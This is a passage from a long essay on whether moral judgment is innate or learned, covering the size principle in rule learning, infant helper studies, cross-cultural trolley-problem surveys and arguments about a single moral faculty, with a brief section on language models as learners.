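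The child also copies her parents' anger. She has seen them get angry when she takes a toy, so she gets angry when another child takes one. Imitation also explains how she can come to condemn things she has never tried, such as murder, because adults almost always show how they feel about murder when they mention it. Once she tends to feel guilty when she does something and angry when others do it, she has the lasting sentiment that Prinz equates with thinking it wrong.

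Two other abilities complete the account. First, people are good at imagining themselves in a victim's place, so they get angry on a stranger's behalf. Monkeys may punish a thief who robs them, but they tend to be indifferent when the victim is a third party. Second, people have feelings about feelings, so adults get angrier at a child who hurts someone and shows no remorse than at one who is sorry.

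None of these abilities is specifically moral. In his commentary, however, Prinz calls the account a "just-so story" and admits that a rule's being learnable does not show that anyone learned it. People might be born ready to feel guilt about certain acts, much as they seem to be born ready to fear spiders. He suggests looking for moral rules that children learn unusually easily or without punishment, and for rules they cannot learn at all.

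The account is better at explaining why a child cares about a rule than how she knows what the rule covers. Suppose a girl feels bad because her parents are angry that she broke a vase. She might conclude that she must not break vases, let vases get broken, or run indoors. Her sadness fits all three rules. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) reports Nichols's further objection that parents do not usually teach this way. He thinks it would take a sadistic parent to train a child by reward and punishment when they could simply state the rule. May thinks children need both kinds of teaching. Parents say "don't lie" without listing the exceptions, and children learn over time that nobody gets punished for a white lie and that hearing one does not hurt much.

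### The size principle

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose how children could work out how far a rule extends. They use what statisticians call the size principle, which psychologists had already applied to word learning. A child who hears the word "dax" three times, each time for a Dalmatian, will probably decide that it means "Dalmatian", because if it meant "dog", it would be odd for all three examples to be Dalmatians. Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the principle on varied data and found evidence that it applies broadly, though they did not study moral rules.

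May illustrates the arithmetic with an imagined friend who owns dice with between six and ten sides, picks one out of sight and rolls it twelve times, getting less than six every time. Any of the dice could produce this result, but a six-sided die lands under six on five rolls out of six, and a ten-sided die on only half. The chance of twelve such rolls in a row is about 11 percent with the six-sided die and about 0.02 percent with the ten-sided one, so the result is about 459 times as likely with the six-sided die.

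Now take a household rule about mud on the carpet. The narrow version forbids treading mud in. The broad version also forbids leaving mud there when somebody else has trodden it in. Suppose there are ten ways of causing the mess and ten ways of allowing it, and that whenever an adult points out a breach, it is equally likely to be any of the things the rule forbids. If the rule is narrow, the chance of the adult picking a particular way of causing the mess is one in ten. If it is broad, the chance is one in twenty, because the adult could just as well have complained about mud that someone had left lying there. Each example of causing therefore doubles the odds on the narrow rule. A child who began by thinking the two equally likely would update like this:

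| Breaches pointed out, all of them acts | Odds on the narrow rule | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

A single scolding for leaving mud on the carpet would rule out the narrow version. The equal numbers are only for convenience. With ten ways of causing the mess and five of allowing it, each example would multiply the odds by one and a half, and five examples would raise them to between seven and eight to one.

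This challenges the claim that general-purpose learning could not choose between the rules. A child who treats the absence of complaints about allowing as evidence will settle on the narrow rule without an innate principle, even though she has heard nothing that contradicts the broad rule and nobody has explained the difference between doing and allowing. May notes that a collection of recorded conversations supports the idea that adults mostly talk to children about what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

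Children could learn the means/side-effect distinction in the same way. Suppose one pupil makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm, knowing that this will make the classmate cry. A rule against upsetting people on purpose covers only the first pupil, while a rule against knowingly upsetting them covers both. If adults only complain about cases like the first, the narrower rule becomes more probable with every complaint.

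It is not clear that adults complain mainly about acts and intended harms. May observes that many everyday wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Adults also scold children for carelessness, such as when they break a window with a ball. Nichols can say that children will then learn a broad rule about carelessness, as his theory predicts. But the theory then depends on what adults actually complain about for each rule, and finding that out for the means/side-effect distinction would require listening to a lot of what adults say to children. The calculation also assumes that adults draw their examples from everything the rule forbids. If they notice acts more readily than omissions, repeated complaints about acts give the child less evidence about the rule than the table suggests.

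### Expecting rules to be about acts

People often reach the narrow reading from fewer examples than the size principle alone would predict. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) starts from an earlier finding that participants needed only one example of someone intentionally producing an outcome to infer that the rule did not cover merely allowing it. Under the size principle, one example in the mud case favors the narrow reading by only two to one.

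An innate bias toward rules about acts would explain this. Ayars and Nichols propose instead that people have noticed that most rules are about acts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this sort of learning in 1955. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single colour in each needs to see only one marble from the next bag to guess the rest. In the same way, a person who has learned many rules, nearly all about acts, will expect the next one to be about acts. If that experience had put the odds at nine to one, a single example would raise them to eighteen to one, a probability of about 95 percent.

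Evidence from adults cannot show which explanation is right, because adults have had decades to learn what rules are like. An innate bias should already be present in children who know very few rules, whereas a learned bias should grow as children learn more rules, or even reverse in a child who has learned mostly rules about allowing.

In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols extends the approach to other features of morality that nativists have considered innate. One is the assumption that an action is permitted unless a rule forbids it, which Mikhail builds into his moral grammar. Nichols thinks children could infer this from how adults teach. If adults seem to be telling a child what she may not do, she can reasonably conclude that whatever they leave out is allowed.

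He also offers an explanation for part of Dwyer's distinction. A child in Australia learns that July is a winter month and may at first suppose that this is true everywhere. When people in films call it a summer month, the easiest explanation is that the month's season depends on where one lives. Children could use disagreement about rules in the same way. Hardly anyone disputes that stealing is wrong, so children treat it as wrong everywhere, but opinions about marrying cousins vary, which suggests that the answer depends on the group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir extend the approach to rules that protect only members of one's own group. Their experiments and computer models suggest that ordinary statistical inference could lead people to such rules without any deep-rooted tribal bias.

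Nativists can fairly reply that they claimed only that learning morality without innate principles was unlikely given how children develop, not that it was logically impossible. Showing that an ideal learner could do it does not show that children do. A mature moral grammar also contains much more than a preference for narrow rules. It has to cover self-defence, duress, provocation, honest mistakes and unreasonable risks, and nobody has applied the size principle to all of these.

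A child must also be able to think of the narrow rule before statistics can favour it. Someone who can't distinguish aiming at a result from merely foreseeing it could never learn a rule that depends on that difference, so Nichols's learner must already be able to draw the distinction. But as Hauser and colleagues themselves allow, the distinction may belong to how people understand actions in general. Mikhail's argument therefore supports innate mental equipment at most, and does not yet establish innate moral principles.

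### Infants who prefer helpers

If babies already had moral preferences, much of this argument about teaching would be irrelevant. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a red circle with googly eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A yellow triangle then pushed it up, or a blue square pushed it down. When offered both shapes, all twelve of the younger infants and fourteen of the sixteen older ones reached for the helper.

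Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. The infants might simply have liked the bounce and connected it with the triangle. Scarf and colleagues shifted which shape infants preferred by changing where the climber bounced. Hamlin's group replied that the climber's goal was harder to tell in these new displays because its eyes did not point uphill.

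Heyes reports that the effect appeared in only 37 percent of experiments by other researchers. In the ManyBabies 4 project, which published its results in 2024, 37 laboratories on five continents ran the same version of the study. They tested 1,018 infants and could use the data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49 percent chose the helper, which is consistent with chance. In a control version, where the shapes pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, about 56 percent preferred the one that pushed it up, which was not reliably different from chance either. Infants of this age may still prefer helpers, but the hill experiment does not reliably show it.

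In another test of infants, described in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a puppet dropped its ball and a second puppet either returned it or took it away. Five-month-olds tended to reach for the puppet that returned the ball, and three-month-olds looked at it longer. Scarf and colleagues suspect that these displays also contain eye-catching events that could account for the infants' choice. The paper describing the test also found that eleven-month-olds did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently.

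The youngest infants in this research were five days old. Geraci and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed them pairs of looping videos, side by side, in which one shape approached or avoided another, or helped or hindered it. Across three experiments, which included 90 newborns according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, the babies looked longer at the friendly scene, but only when the shapes were interacting socially. Heyes complains that psychologists who study infants generally treat early behaviour as innate even though infants are prodigious learners. But a five-day-old has had far less time to learn than a six-month-old, so this is the best evidence here that something is inborn. It shows that friendly scenes hold a newborn's attention, which can happen without the baby judging anything to be right or wrong.

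Even if infants really like helpers, their preference need not be moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that infants take helping as a sign that two characters are close, not that the helper is good. For example, an infant who is surprised to see a helper later hinder the same character may be thinking about their friendship. One way to tell these explanations apart is to test what infants expect when the helper meets somebody new.

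*Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (Zeng, Gill and Sommerville, 2026) tested whether infants aged 12 to 24 months infer moral character. The infants watched an aggressor attack a victim while a third character either protected the victim or stood by, and then saw one of the characters divide things between two recipients. They expected protectors and victims to divide them equally, and had no expectation of bystanders. They expected aggressors to be unfair in the first experiment, with 160 infants, but not in the second, with 96. This is closer to judging character than anything in the hill studies. But these infants had at least a year of social experience, and an exploratory analysis linked their inferences to how much social contact they had, as one might expect if they were partly learning from it.

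### Language models as learners

May suggests another test, which is to place AI systems in the conditions of human children. If they failed to learn moral rules, this would count against Nichols's account, and if they succeeded it would presumably count in its favour. Large language models have not been in those conditions, but they are general-purpose learners whose designers gave them no moral grammar. By learning to predict text, they have come to distinguish killing from letting die, and lying from keeping quiet, in cases nobody had written down. This makes it harder to maintain that experience contains too little evidence of moral distinctions for general-purpose learning to find them.

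The nativist's claim was about children, however, who learn from very different evidence. A child hears something like a hundred million words by early adolescence, while developers train large models on trillions. The models' training text is also full of adults' considered verdicts, in court judgments, advice columns, sermons and many discussions of the trolley problem, none of which a four-year-old has read. Developers then train the models further on people's ratings of their answers, so a model that excuses Denise and condemns Frank may have learned to do so from philosophers' writing or from these ratings.

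Failure would not settle much either, because children have evidence that text leaves out. They get hurt, see the faces of people they have hurt, and find out what happens when they do it again. A more informative experiment would train a model only on the amount and kind of speech a young child hears, with no explicit discussion of means or omissions, and then give it one example of a new rule. Linguists in the BabyLM Challenge already train models on child-sized collections of text to study grammar. If the model in the proposed experiment generalized from the example to a rule about acts, that would show that the evidence was rich enough for at least one learner with no moral principles built in. Researchers would still need to study children to find out whether they learn the same way.

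### Innate but not moral, specialised but not innate

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is meant to show that whatever fills the gap between children's experience and their moral judgments is both innate and specifically moral. It could show that something is innate without showing that it is moral. Prinz illustrates this with a flea circus, in which fleas appear to toss a tiny ball to one another. The trainer has coated the ball with a chemical they dislike, and each flea is only kicking it away. The reaction is innate, but it evolved for avoiding noxious chemicals, not for playing ball.

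A newborn's attention to faces or to friendly scenes may be like this, and so may people's distress at someone else's pain. In a 1959 experiment, rats stopped pressing a lever for food when they saw another rat getting shocks. Prinz points out that a cry of pain is a good sign of danger, so an animal that finds it unpleasant need not care about the one in pain. Parents could still use this distress to teach a child not to hit.

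Heyes doubts that even this much is innate. Newborns cry when they hear crying, but Heyes thinks this is because they have learned to connect the sound of their own crying with feeling bad, not because they have inborn sympathy. They cry more at a recording of themselves than at another newborn, and more at another newborn than at a six-month-old. Adults' reactions are also easy to change. In one experiment, after smiling just 16 times while seeing someone grimace, people became more likely to smile at a grimace.

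Conversely, an ability can be specialised without being innate, and Heyes calls such an ability a "gadget". Gadgets can improve over generations as groups keep the versions that work. Heyes compares this kind of inheritance to the West African method of preparing bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The method involves several stages of scraping, grating, washing and boiling, and anyone who tried to discover it alone would probably die before succeeding. It is clearly specialised, but no one thinks it is inherited genetically. A moral code, and perhaps the habits of thought that go with it, could be passed down in the same way.

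To find out, Heyes argues, researchers would have to distinguish between learning *from* people and learning *about* them. A boy who discovers that his sister hits back has learned something about her. If he sees his mother's face when he hits his sister, and comes to feel as his mother does about it, he has learned from his mother, whether or not she meant to teach him. Only learning from people passes a morality on. Experiments and computer models can show how children might learn this way, but researchers have to observe children's everyday lives to see how they actually do. The recorded conversations that Nichols relies on are a start, but transcripts leave out facial expressions.

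## How far people across cultures agree on moral dilemmas

If children learn morality entirely from other people, we might expect moral judgments to vary from one society to the next, whereas innate moral principles should lead people everywhere to agree about at least some cases. Neither pattern is certain to follow, because many societies could teach the same lesson, and an innate moral grammar can allow some variation between societies. But the two accounts lead us to expect different kinds of variation, and psychologists can now compare judgments of trolley problems from dozens of countries.

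### The Moral Sense Test

In its first year, more than 30,000 people from 120 countries visited the Moral Sense Test, the website where Hauser and colleagues posted the cases of Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar. The trolley results come from a smaller and less varied group. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) analysed the answers of about 5,000 visitors, most of them from English-speaking countries. The comparison of Denise's and Frank's cases used answers from 2,646 people, 2,218 of them from the United States.

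Among these visitors, 89 percent thought it permissible for Denise to turn the trolley, and 11 percent thought it permissible for Frank to shove the man. In the loop cases, 72 percent thought Oscar's act was permissible, and 56 percent thought Ned's was. The chapter by Hauser and colleagues gives 55 percent for Ned and the same figures for the other three. This one-point difference is well within the margin of error of about three points either way.

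The comparison used only each person's first answer, so different people judged Ned and Oscar, and we can't tell from the percentages how many individuals would distinguish between them. If everyone who accepts Ned's act would also accept Oscar's, then 56 percent accept both, 28 percent reject both, and 16 percent accept only Oscar's. The share who accept only Oscar's could be higher if some people would accept Ned's act but not Oscar's, but it could not exceed 44 percent, the share who rejected Ned's. So the means/side-effect distinction makes Oscar's act acceptable and Ned's unacceptable for only a minority. By the same reasoning, at least 78 percent would accept Denise's act and reject Frank's, but those two acts differ in several ways.

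Hauser and colleagues checked whether the pattern held in different groups within the sample. They calculated that a group needed 22 members to give them a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference between Denise and Frank as large as the one in the whole sample. They tested the 33 groups that were large enough, defined by country, ethnicity, religion, education, age, sex and exposure to moral philosophy. In all 33, significantly more people accepted Denise's act than Frank's, and three smaller groups showed the same difference. The chapter, which sets a lower minimum and so includes more countries, reports one exception, Ireland, where the difference among 16 people fell just short of statistical significance. This is no reason to think that the Irish judge differently, because a test that misses a real difference one time in twenty will occasionally miss one in more than forty groups.

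A group passes the test if more of its members accept Denise's act than Frank's, whatever the actual percentages. Of the 24 people from India, 88 percent of those asked about Denise accepted her act, and nobody accepted Frank's. For the 31 people from Brazil, the figures were 82 and 29 percent. For 18 American Indians and Alaska Natives, they were 40 and 7 percent, so most of this tiny group rejected Denise's act as well as Frank's. All three groups count as showing the shared pattern. (The journal paper's table also has 90 percent of men accepting Frank's act. This must be a misprint, since men made up more than half the sample and the overall figure was 11 percent.)

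The difference between Ned and Oscar is much smaller, so a group needs 391 people for the same 95 percent chance of detecting it. Only the United States supplied that many. Hauser and colleagues could test 16 groups, none based on country or ethnicity, and in every one more people accepted Oscar's act than Ned's. The Moral Sense Test therefore provides no comparison between countries for the pair of cases that best isolates double effect.

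The gap also varied within the sample, from 25 points among people in their twenties to 9 points among people in their forties. It was 25 points among those who had studied moral philosophy, where double effect is a standard topic, and 13 points among everyone else. A separate analysis of people who judged both cases in one sitting found no reliable effect of studying philosophy, but only 5.8 percent of them gave the two cases different verdicts, so there was little data for detecting an effect.

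In 2012, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had committed research misconduct, including fabricating and falsifying data, in studies of monkeys. Its findings did not concern the Moral Sense Test or Hauser's other studies of human moral judgment.

### The same order in 42 countries

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) repeated the main comparison with far more people. They used the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars that also offered the classic trolley cases. They analysed answers in ten languages from 70,000 people in 42 countries, with at least 200 people from each country. Visitors saw pictures of the two possible outcomes and answered "What should the man in blue do?" for a switch case, a footbridge case and a loop case like Ned's.

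In every country, more people chose the sacrifice in the switch case than in the loop case, and more in the loop case than in the footbridge case. The approval rates, however, differed greatly from those on the Moral Sense Test.

| Case | Hauser and colleagues, share of visitors | Awad and colleagues, average of 42 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch (Denise) | 89% | 81% |
| Loop-weight (Oscar) | 72% | Not asked |
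| Loop-means (Ned) | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge (Frank) | 11% | 51% |

Smaller studies mostly support this agreement on order. Many Labs 2, an earlier project that Awad and colleagues cite, compared the three cases in 19 countries. In 17 of them, people preferred the sacrifice in the switch case to the one in the loop case, although the difference was statistically significant in only 11. The other two countries typically had about 39 people per case, few enough for chance to reverse a small difference.

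But the order does not show that people everywhere use double effect, because people who disliked pushing and felt slightly uneasy about looping tracks would produce the same order. The shove and the new danger could explain the drop from loop to footbridge. The loop itself could explain part of the drop from switch to loop, since Oscar's act was 17 points less popular than Denise's on the Moral Sense Test. Awad and colleagues had no case like Oscar's, so they could not tell how much of the drop from switch to loop was due to the means/side-effect distinction.

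Awad and colleagues found that the gap between switch and loop was about the same size in all the countries with large samples. The gap between loop and footbridge varied a good deal even among those countries, so small samples are unlikely to explain the variation. The researchers conclude that culture strongly influences how people respond to the footbridge case.

### Approval rates and what moves them

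In one survey, 11 percent of people accepted Frank's act, while 51 percent accepted the same kind of act in the other. Few visitors to either site were typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 Moral Machine respondents who also filled in a questionnaire about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73 percent had a college education. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of this kind of sacrifice has risen for decades, to between 45 and 60 percent among people born after 1990.

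The question asked may also affect approval rates. Hauser and colleagues asked whether the act was morally permissible, and Awad and colleagues asked what the man should do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) describes a study in which 85 percent of people said they would sacrifice one person to save five, but only 65 percent considered it permissible. An approval rate therefore depends on who answers and what the researchers ask, so comparisons between countries are safest when the respondents and the questions are as similar as possible.

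Even within a single survey, countries differ. People in China and Japan were much less willing to choose the sacrifice than people in the United States. Earlier researchers often described similar results as a difference between East and West. Awad and colleagues found that this description exaggerates the difference, because the United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Asian ones. Asian countries differ widely from one another.

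Awad and colleagues connect these differences to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, people chose the sacrifice more often where relational mobility was higher. The correlations were 0.67 for the switch case, 0.56 for the loop case and 0.64 for the footbridge case, and the association remained after they allowed for individualism, wealth and religiosity. Their explanation is that people who endorse the sacrifice come across as less trustworthy. Seeming untrustworthy is a greater risk where friends are hard to replace, so people there may keep such opinions to themselves or never form them. But the evidence that these opinions damage a person's reputation comes from Western countries, where relational mobility is high. Nobody had yet shown that they do the same damage in societies with low relational mobility,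 which is where the explanation most depends on it.

### Forty-five countries and the means/side-effect distinction

Bago, Hartanto and Tiong (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, came closer to testing double effect across cultures. With a large international team, they repeated a 2009 experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues on intention and personal force. They ran it in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. An agent uses personal force when he moves the victim with his own muscular strength, as Frank does with his shove. Participants rated each act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

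People in all three clusters objected more to an act that used personal force. A 2024 review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, adds that participants in all 45 countries were more favourable to the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Greene and colleagues had also found that the influence of personal force depends on whether the agent intends the harm as a means. Bago and colleagues found this interaction again in the Western cluster, both in trolley stories and in matching stories about a speedboat. In the Eastern cluster the evidence was inconclusive throughout. In the Southern cluster they found good evidence only for the trolley stories, and only if they included participants already familiar with such dilemmas.

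Bago and colleagues had 9,844 participants in the trolley part of this study including people familiar with such dilemmas, and 3,984 without them. Trolley problems have evidently spread widely through books, classes and the internet. Some of the agreement among people in different countries could therefore exist because participants had already seen the same puzzle and the same discussions of it.

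The study's strongest evidence for a universal effect is for an aversion to personal force, which can be explained without the principle of double effect. Its evidence on intentions in the East and South was inconclusive, but that does not show that people there ignore them. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) reports some direct evidence for the means/side-effect distinction outside the West. In its sample of 659 people from Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada, both the Russians and the Westerners judged harm in moral dilemmas less permissible as a means than as a side effect.

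Jiang and Harvey compared only two countries, England and China, but varied more than whether the dilemma involved throwing a switch or pushing someone. They asked people how likely they would be to act, and how many people out of 100 they thought would find the act morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to throw a switch than to push someone. The Chinese participants were less willing than the English to throw the switch, and they showed a larger gap between what they would do and what they thought others would accept. Jiang and Harvey infer that other people's opinions influenced the Chinese participants more, which fits the explanation from relational mobility.

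They also varied whether the trolley would kill people or only injure them, and this made no difference in either country. As Jiang and Harvey point out, a moral grammar like Mikhail's predicts this, because its rule against battery forbids harmful contact whether or not the victim dies. The result gives the theory modest support, since the English sample had only 94 people and a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

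### Small-scale societies

Most people in these surveys had an internet connection, and many had been to university. Small-scale societies are a harder test of universality because their members have had much less contact with the same schools, laws and films.

Hauser and colleagues report an early attempt to test such dilemmas with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The anthropologist Frank Marlowe replaced the trolley with a herd of stampeding elephants. In one story, a man in a jeep can drive at the herd and turn it away from five people, but it will then trample one person on the other side of a grove. In the other, someone can stop the herd by throwing a heavy person out of a tree. According to Hauser and colleagues, the Hadza seemed to judge these cases as Western internet users judge the trolley cases of Denise and Frank. But the result was preliminary, they gave no numbers,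 and the two stories, like the original pair, could not have shown which difference between them mattered.

Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser (2010) translated moral dilemmas into Tseltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, and presented them to people in a rural farming community. These participants judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, as people in large industrial societies do. But they did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions, though a more educated and less rural Maya group did. Further questions suggested that the rural participants understood the stories and saw an agent who acts as more of a cause than one who lets something happen, but they did not seem to think that this made the act worse.

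This is some of the best evidence that the means/side-effect distinction is widespread. It also counts against treating every distinction that Western participants draw as part of a universal grammar. Hauser and colleagues' largely Western respondents drew both distinctions, and their answers alone gave no obvious way to tell which one would hold more widely across cultures.

People in small-scale societies are not consistently more or less likely than people in industrial ones to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, report high acceptance of such sacrifices in a horticultural population in Nicaragua. *Beyond Trolleyology*, however, cites a study in which indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater number. Living in a small community without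 much schooling evidently does not determine how people judge these dilemmas.

In 2016, Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones to see how much moral judgments depend on whether someone causes harm on purpose or by accident. People in all ten societies took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but the degree varied greatly between societies and also depended on the kind of wrong. People in Los Angeles gave intentions a great deal of weight, while people on the Fijian island of Yasawa gave them very little. Awad and colleagues write that some small-scale societies don't distinguish between accidental and intentional wrongs at all.

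The death in Oscar's case is a side effect rather than an accident, because he knows that the man will die. Still, the principle of double effect depends on whether an agent intends a harm, so one would expect it to matter less to people who care little about intentions. Ned's and Oscar's cases, suitably translated, would be a good way to test this on Yasawa. If people there distinguished means from side effects but largely ignored whether a harm was deliberate, this would suggest that the distinction does not depend on a general concern with intentions.

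### Parameters, errors and learned norms

Defenders of universal moral grammar can attribute variation either to parameters or to performance.

The rural Maya are the most promising case for a parameter. A principle that actions are worse than omissions could be switched on or off, and this community might have it off. But the comparison group was also Maya, and differed in being more educated and less rural. More schooling does not normally reset a parameter of grammar, so the pattern looks more like something people learn from particular institutions, such as schools or courts, though two communities are too few to establish this.

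Approval rates are harder to explain with parameters. Countries' approval rates in the footbridge case are spread over a range, whereas languages fall into two or three groups on word order. This spread alone does not refute the idea, because a country's average could hide a mixture of people with different settings. But people within one culture disagree too. The respondents who split 56 to 44 over Ned were mostly Americans, and no group of English speakers would split that way over whether to say "eat apples" or "apples eat". If Americans set their moral parameters from a shared culture, they should agree much more.

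A defender could instead attribute the order of the cases to competence and the approval rates to performance. Relational mobility gives this some support, since the answers of people who hide unpopular opinions don't show what they think. But Awad and colleagues surveyed people on a website, where they had less reason to hide their opinions from friends. Ned's case is also a problem for the proposal, because Mikhail's rules forbid his act, so the 56 percent who accepted it would all have to be making performance errors. Linguists do attribute some judgments to error, but they usually have independent evidence, such as that people correct themselves when given more time or that the sentence overloads memory. Moral grammarians would need similar evidence that approval rates in different countries converge when people answer under better conditions.

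Prinz objected to the linguistic analogy partly because he expected moral variation to differ from variation between languages. Changing a parameter in a language produces an arbitrary difference in kind, since a community gains nothing by putting its adjectives after its nouns. Prinz predicted that moral differences would be matters of degree and would suit each society's circumstances, as one would expect if people had learned their norms. He also complained that Hauser and colleagues had given no percentages for their samples from other countries, so a shared preference for Denise's act over Frank's could hide large differences in how many people held it.

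The later data largely support his view of how judgments vary. Approval differs by degrees, and relational mobility is the kind of social circumstance he had in mind. The evidence for his more specific guesses is weaker. He suggested that highly collectivist societies, which care more about the good of the group, might be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But Bago and colleagues found no strong association between collectivism and judgments of the dilemmas, and Awad and colleagues found particularly low approval in China and Japan, which psychologists usually class as collectivist. An account that can explain either higher or lower approval in such societies after the fact has not yet explained much. The same is true of a moral grammar if any unexpected answer can be classed as an error.

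Prinz also has to explain why the order of the cases is so stable while the approval rates vary. If societies teach norms that suit their circumstances, one might expect at least one society to prefer the shove to the switch, but none of the 42 countries did. He can reply that people everywhere find it more upsetting to imagine shoving a man to his death than throwing a switch, and that no society has much to gain by teaching them otherwise.

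## Why agreement in judgments does not show a single faculty

In all 42 countries of the Moral Machine study, more people accepted the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case. An innate moral faculty would explain this. The argument from shared judgments to a faculty has four premises:

1. People from very different backgrounds rank certain moral cases in the same order.
2. Hardly anyone taught them how to judge such cases, so the agreement must come from something their minds have in common.
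3. A single set of principles, such as the principle of double effect, fits their judgments.
4. If a single set of principles fits people's judgments, then a single mental system, specialised for morality, applies those principles.

Together, these premises would imply that everyone has a moral faculty. The trolley surveys support the claim about rank order. Psychologists still dispute whether people could have learned to judge this way, and the doctrine of double effect only roughly fits the survey answers. But even if the first three premises were true, the argument would fail, because agreement in judgments does not support the fourth.

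### One set of principles, many possible mechanisms

In his commentary on Hauser and colleagues, Mallon argues that studies of moral dilemmas provide no evidence for "one mental faculty rather than several, hundreds, or thousands". He allows that people may share innate moral rules, and that these studies help to show whether the mechanisms behind moral judgment are universal.

He relies on the distinction between external and internal accounts, which linguists had argued over and Shaun Nichols had applied to moral psychology in *Innateness and moral psychology* (2005). In linguistics, an external account is a grammar that predicts which sentences speakers will accept, whether or not anything in their heads corresponds to its rules. An internal account describes the mechanisms that make speakers accept those sentences. The third premise is external because it concerns only which principles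 fit the judgments. The fourth makes an internal claim, so it needs separate evidence.

Mallon connects this with the levels of description that Mikhail took from David Marr. Principles that fit people's judgments only describe the problem the mind solves, and many procedures can solve the same problem. One clerk can add a column of figures, or three clerks can each add a third of it and a fourth can combine their subtotals. The total is the same either way, so nobody could tell from it how many clerks there were.

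Even if the rules were innate, we would still not know how many mechanisms there are. Mallon points out that people could reliably come to judge in line with a rule that is not stored anywhere in their minds.

Many separate mechanisms can produce as much agreement as a single faculty if everyone has the same ones. People everywhere fall for many of the same visual illusions because they share the same visual processes, even though colour, motion and depth are processed separately. Separate moral mechanisms could each vary from person to person, but agreement would favour a single faculty only if that variation were likely to cause more disagreement than a single faculty would.

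### Two halves of double effect

Mallon's concrete example is Nichols's proposal about double effect. In *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, Kürthy (2019) lists the conditions in the version of the principle that Nichols uses. The act the agent intends must be permissible, the agent must foresee the bad effect without intending it, there must be no way to achieve the good effect without the bad one, and the bad effect must not be out of proportion to the good.

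Nichols suggests that two systems handle these conditions. One reasons about rules that apply whatever a person wants, such as the rule against murder, and leads people to object when an act violates the condition about permissibility or the one about intention. The other works out how to get the best results with the fewest bad effects, and leads people to object when there was a less harmful way or when the harm is too great.

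In Frank's case, the rule system classes the act as wrong because he uses the man as a means, even though five lives outweigh one in the other system. In Denise's case, neither system classes the act as wrong. If Denise instead turned the trolley away from one person and toward five, the rule system might not class the act as wrong, since she would not intend the deaths, but the system that weighs results would. Someone with these two systems would judge all three acts as double effect requires without having the principle in mind, consciously or unconsciously. Neither system has to be specific to morality. People also follow rules of etiquette regardless of their own wishes, and they weigh advantages and disadvantages whenever they plan a journey.

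Some evidence supports this division. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, gave participants versions of the switch and footbridge dilemmas with as little emotional force as possible, and the usual difference in judgments remained. This suggests that rules contribute something that strong emotion does not. In another experiment, participants distinguished between breaking a moral rule and acting wrongly all things considered, as one would expect if checking rules were only one influence on the final judgment. But a single faculty could also make this distinction. Mikhail's moral grammar does, because it first classifies Denise's act as battery and then as justified by double effect.

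There are other alternatives besides Nichols's. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, reviews five kinds of explanation for how people distinguish means from side effects. These are based on judgments about causes, judgments about intentions, a moral grammar, planning one's own actions, and learning from reward and punishment. Only the moral grammar explanation makes the distinction a basic feature of a system for morality.

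### Two models with the same verdicts

A toy example with two models of how a person judges shows how little we can learn from shared verdicts about what produced them. Under Model A, using harm as a means is never permissible, and any other act is permissible if it saves more lives than are lost. Model B takes the number of lives saved, subtracts the number lost, and subtracts another 6 if the harm is a means. The act is permissible if the result is above zero.

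| Case | Harm is a | Model A | Score in Model B | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise (switch) | Side effect | Permissible | 5 − 1 = 4 | Permissible |
| Oscar (loop-weight) | Side effect | Permissible | 5 − 1 = 4 | Permissible |
| Frank (footbridge) | Means | Forbidden | 5 − 1 − 6 = −2 | Forbidden |
| Ned (loop-means) | Means | Forbidden | 5 − 1 − 6 = −2 | Forbidden |
| Frank, with 1,000 people to save | Means | Forbidden | 1,000 − 1 − 6 = 993 | Permissible |

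We can compare the models by calculating a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if Model A is correct divided by the probability of the same data if Model B is correct. Both models predict the verdicts on the four original cases with certainty, so the ratio is 1. A researcher who began by thinking Model A three times as likely as Model B should still think so after seeing those verdicts. If 10,000 more people in another 50 countries gave the same four answers, the ratio would still be 1.

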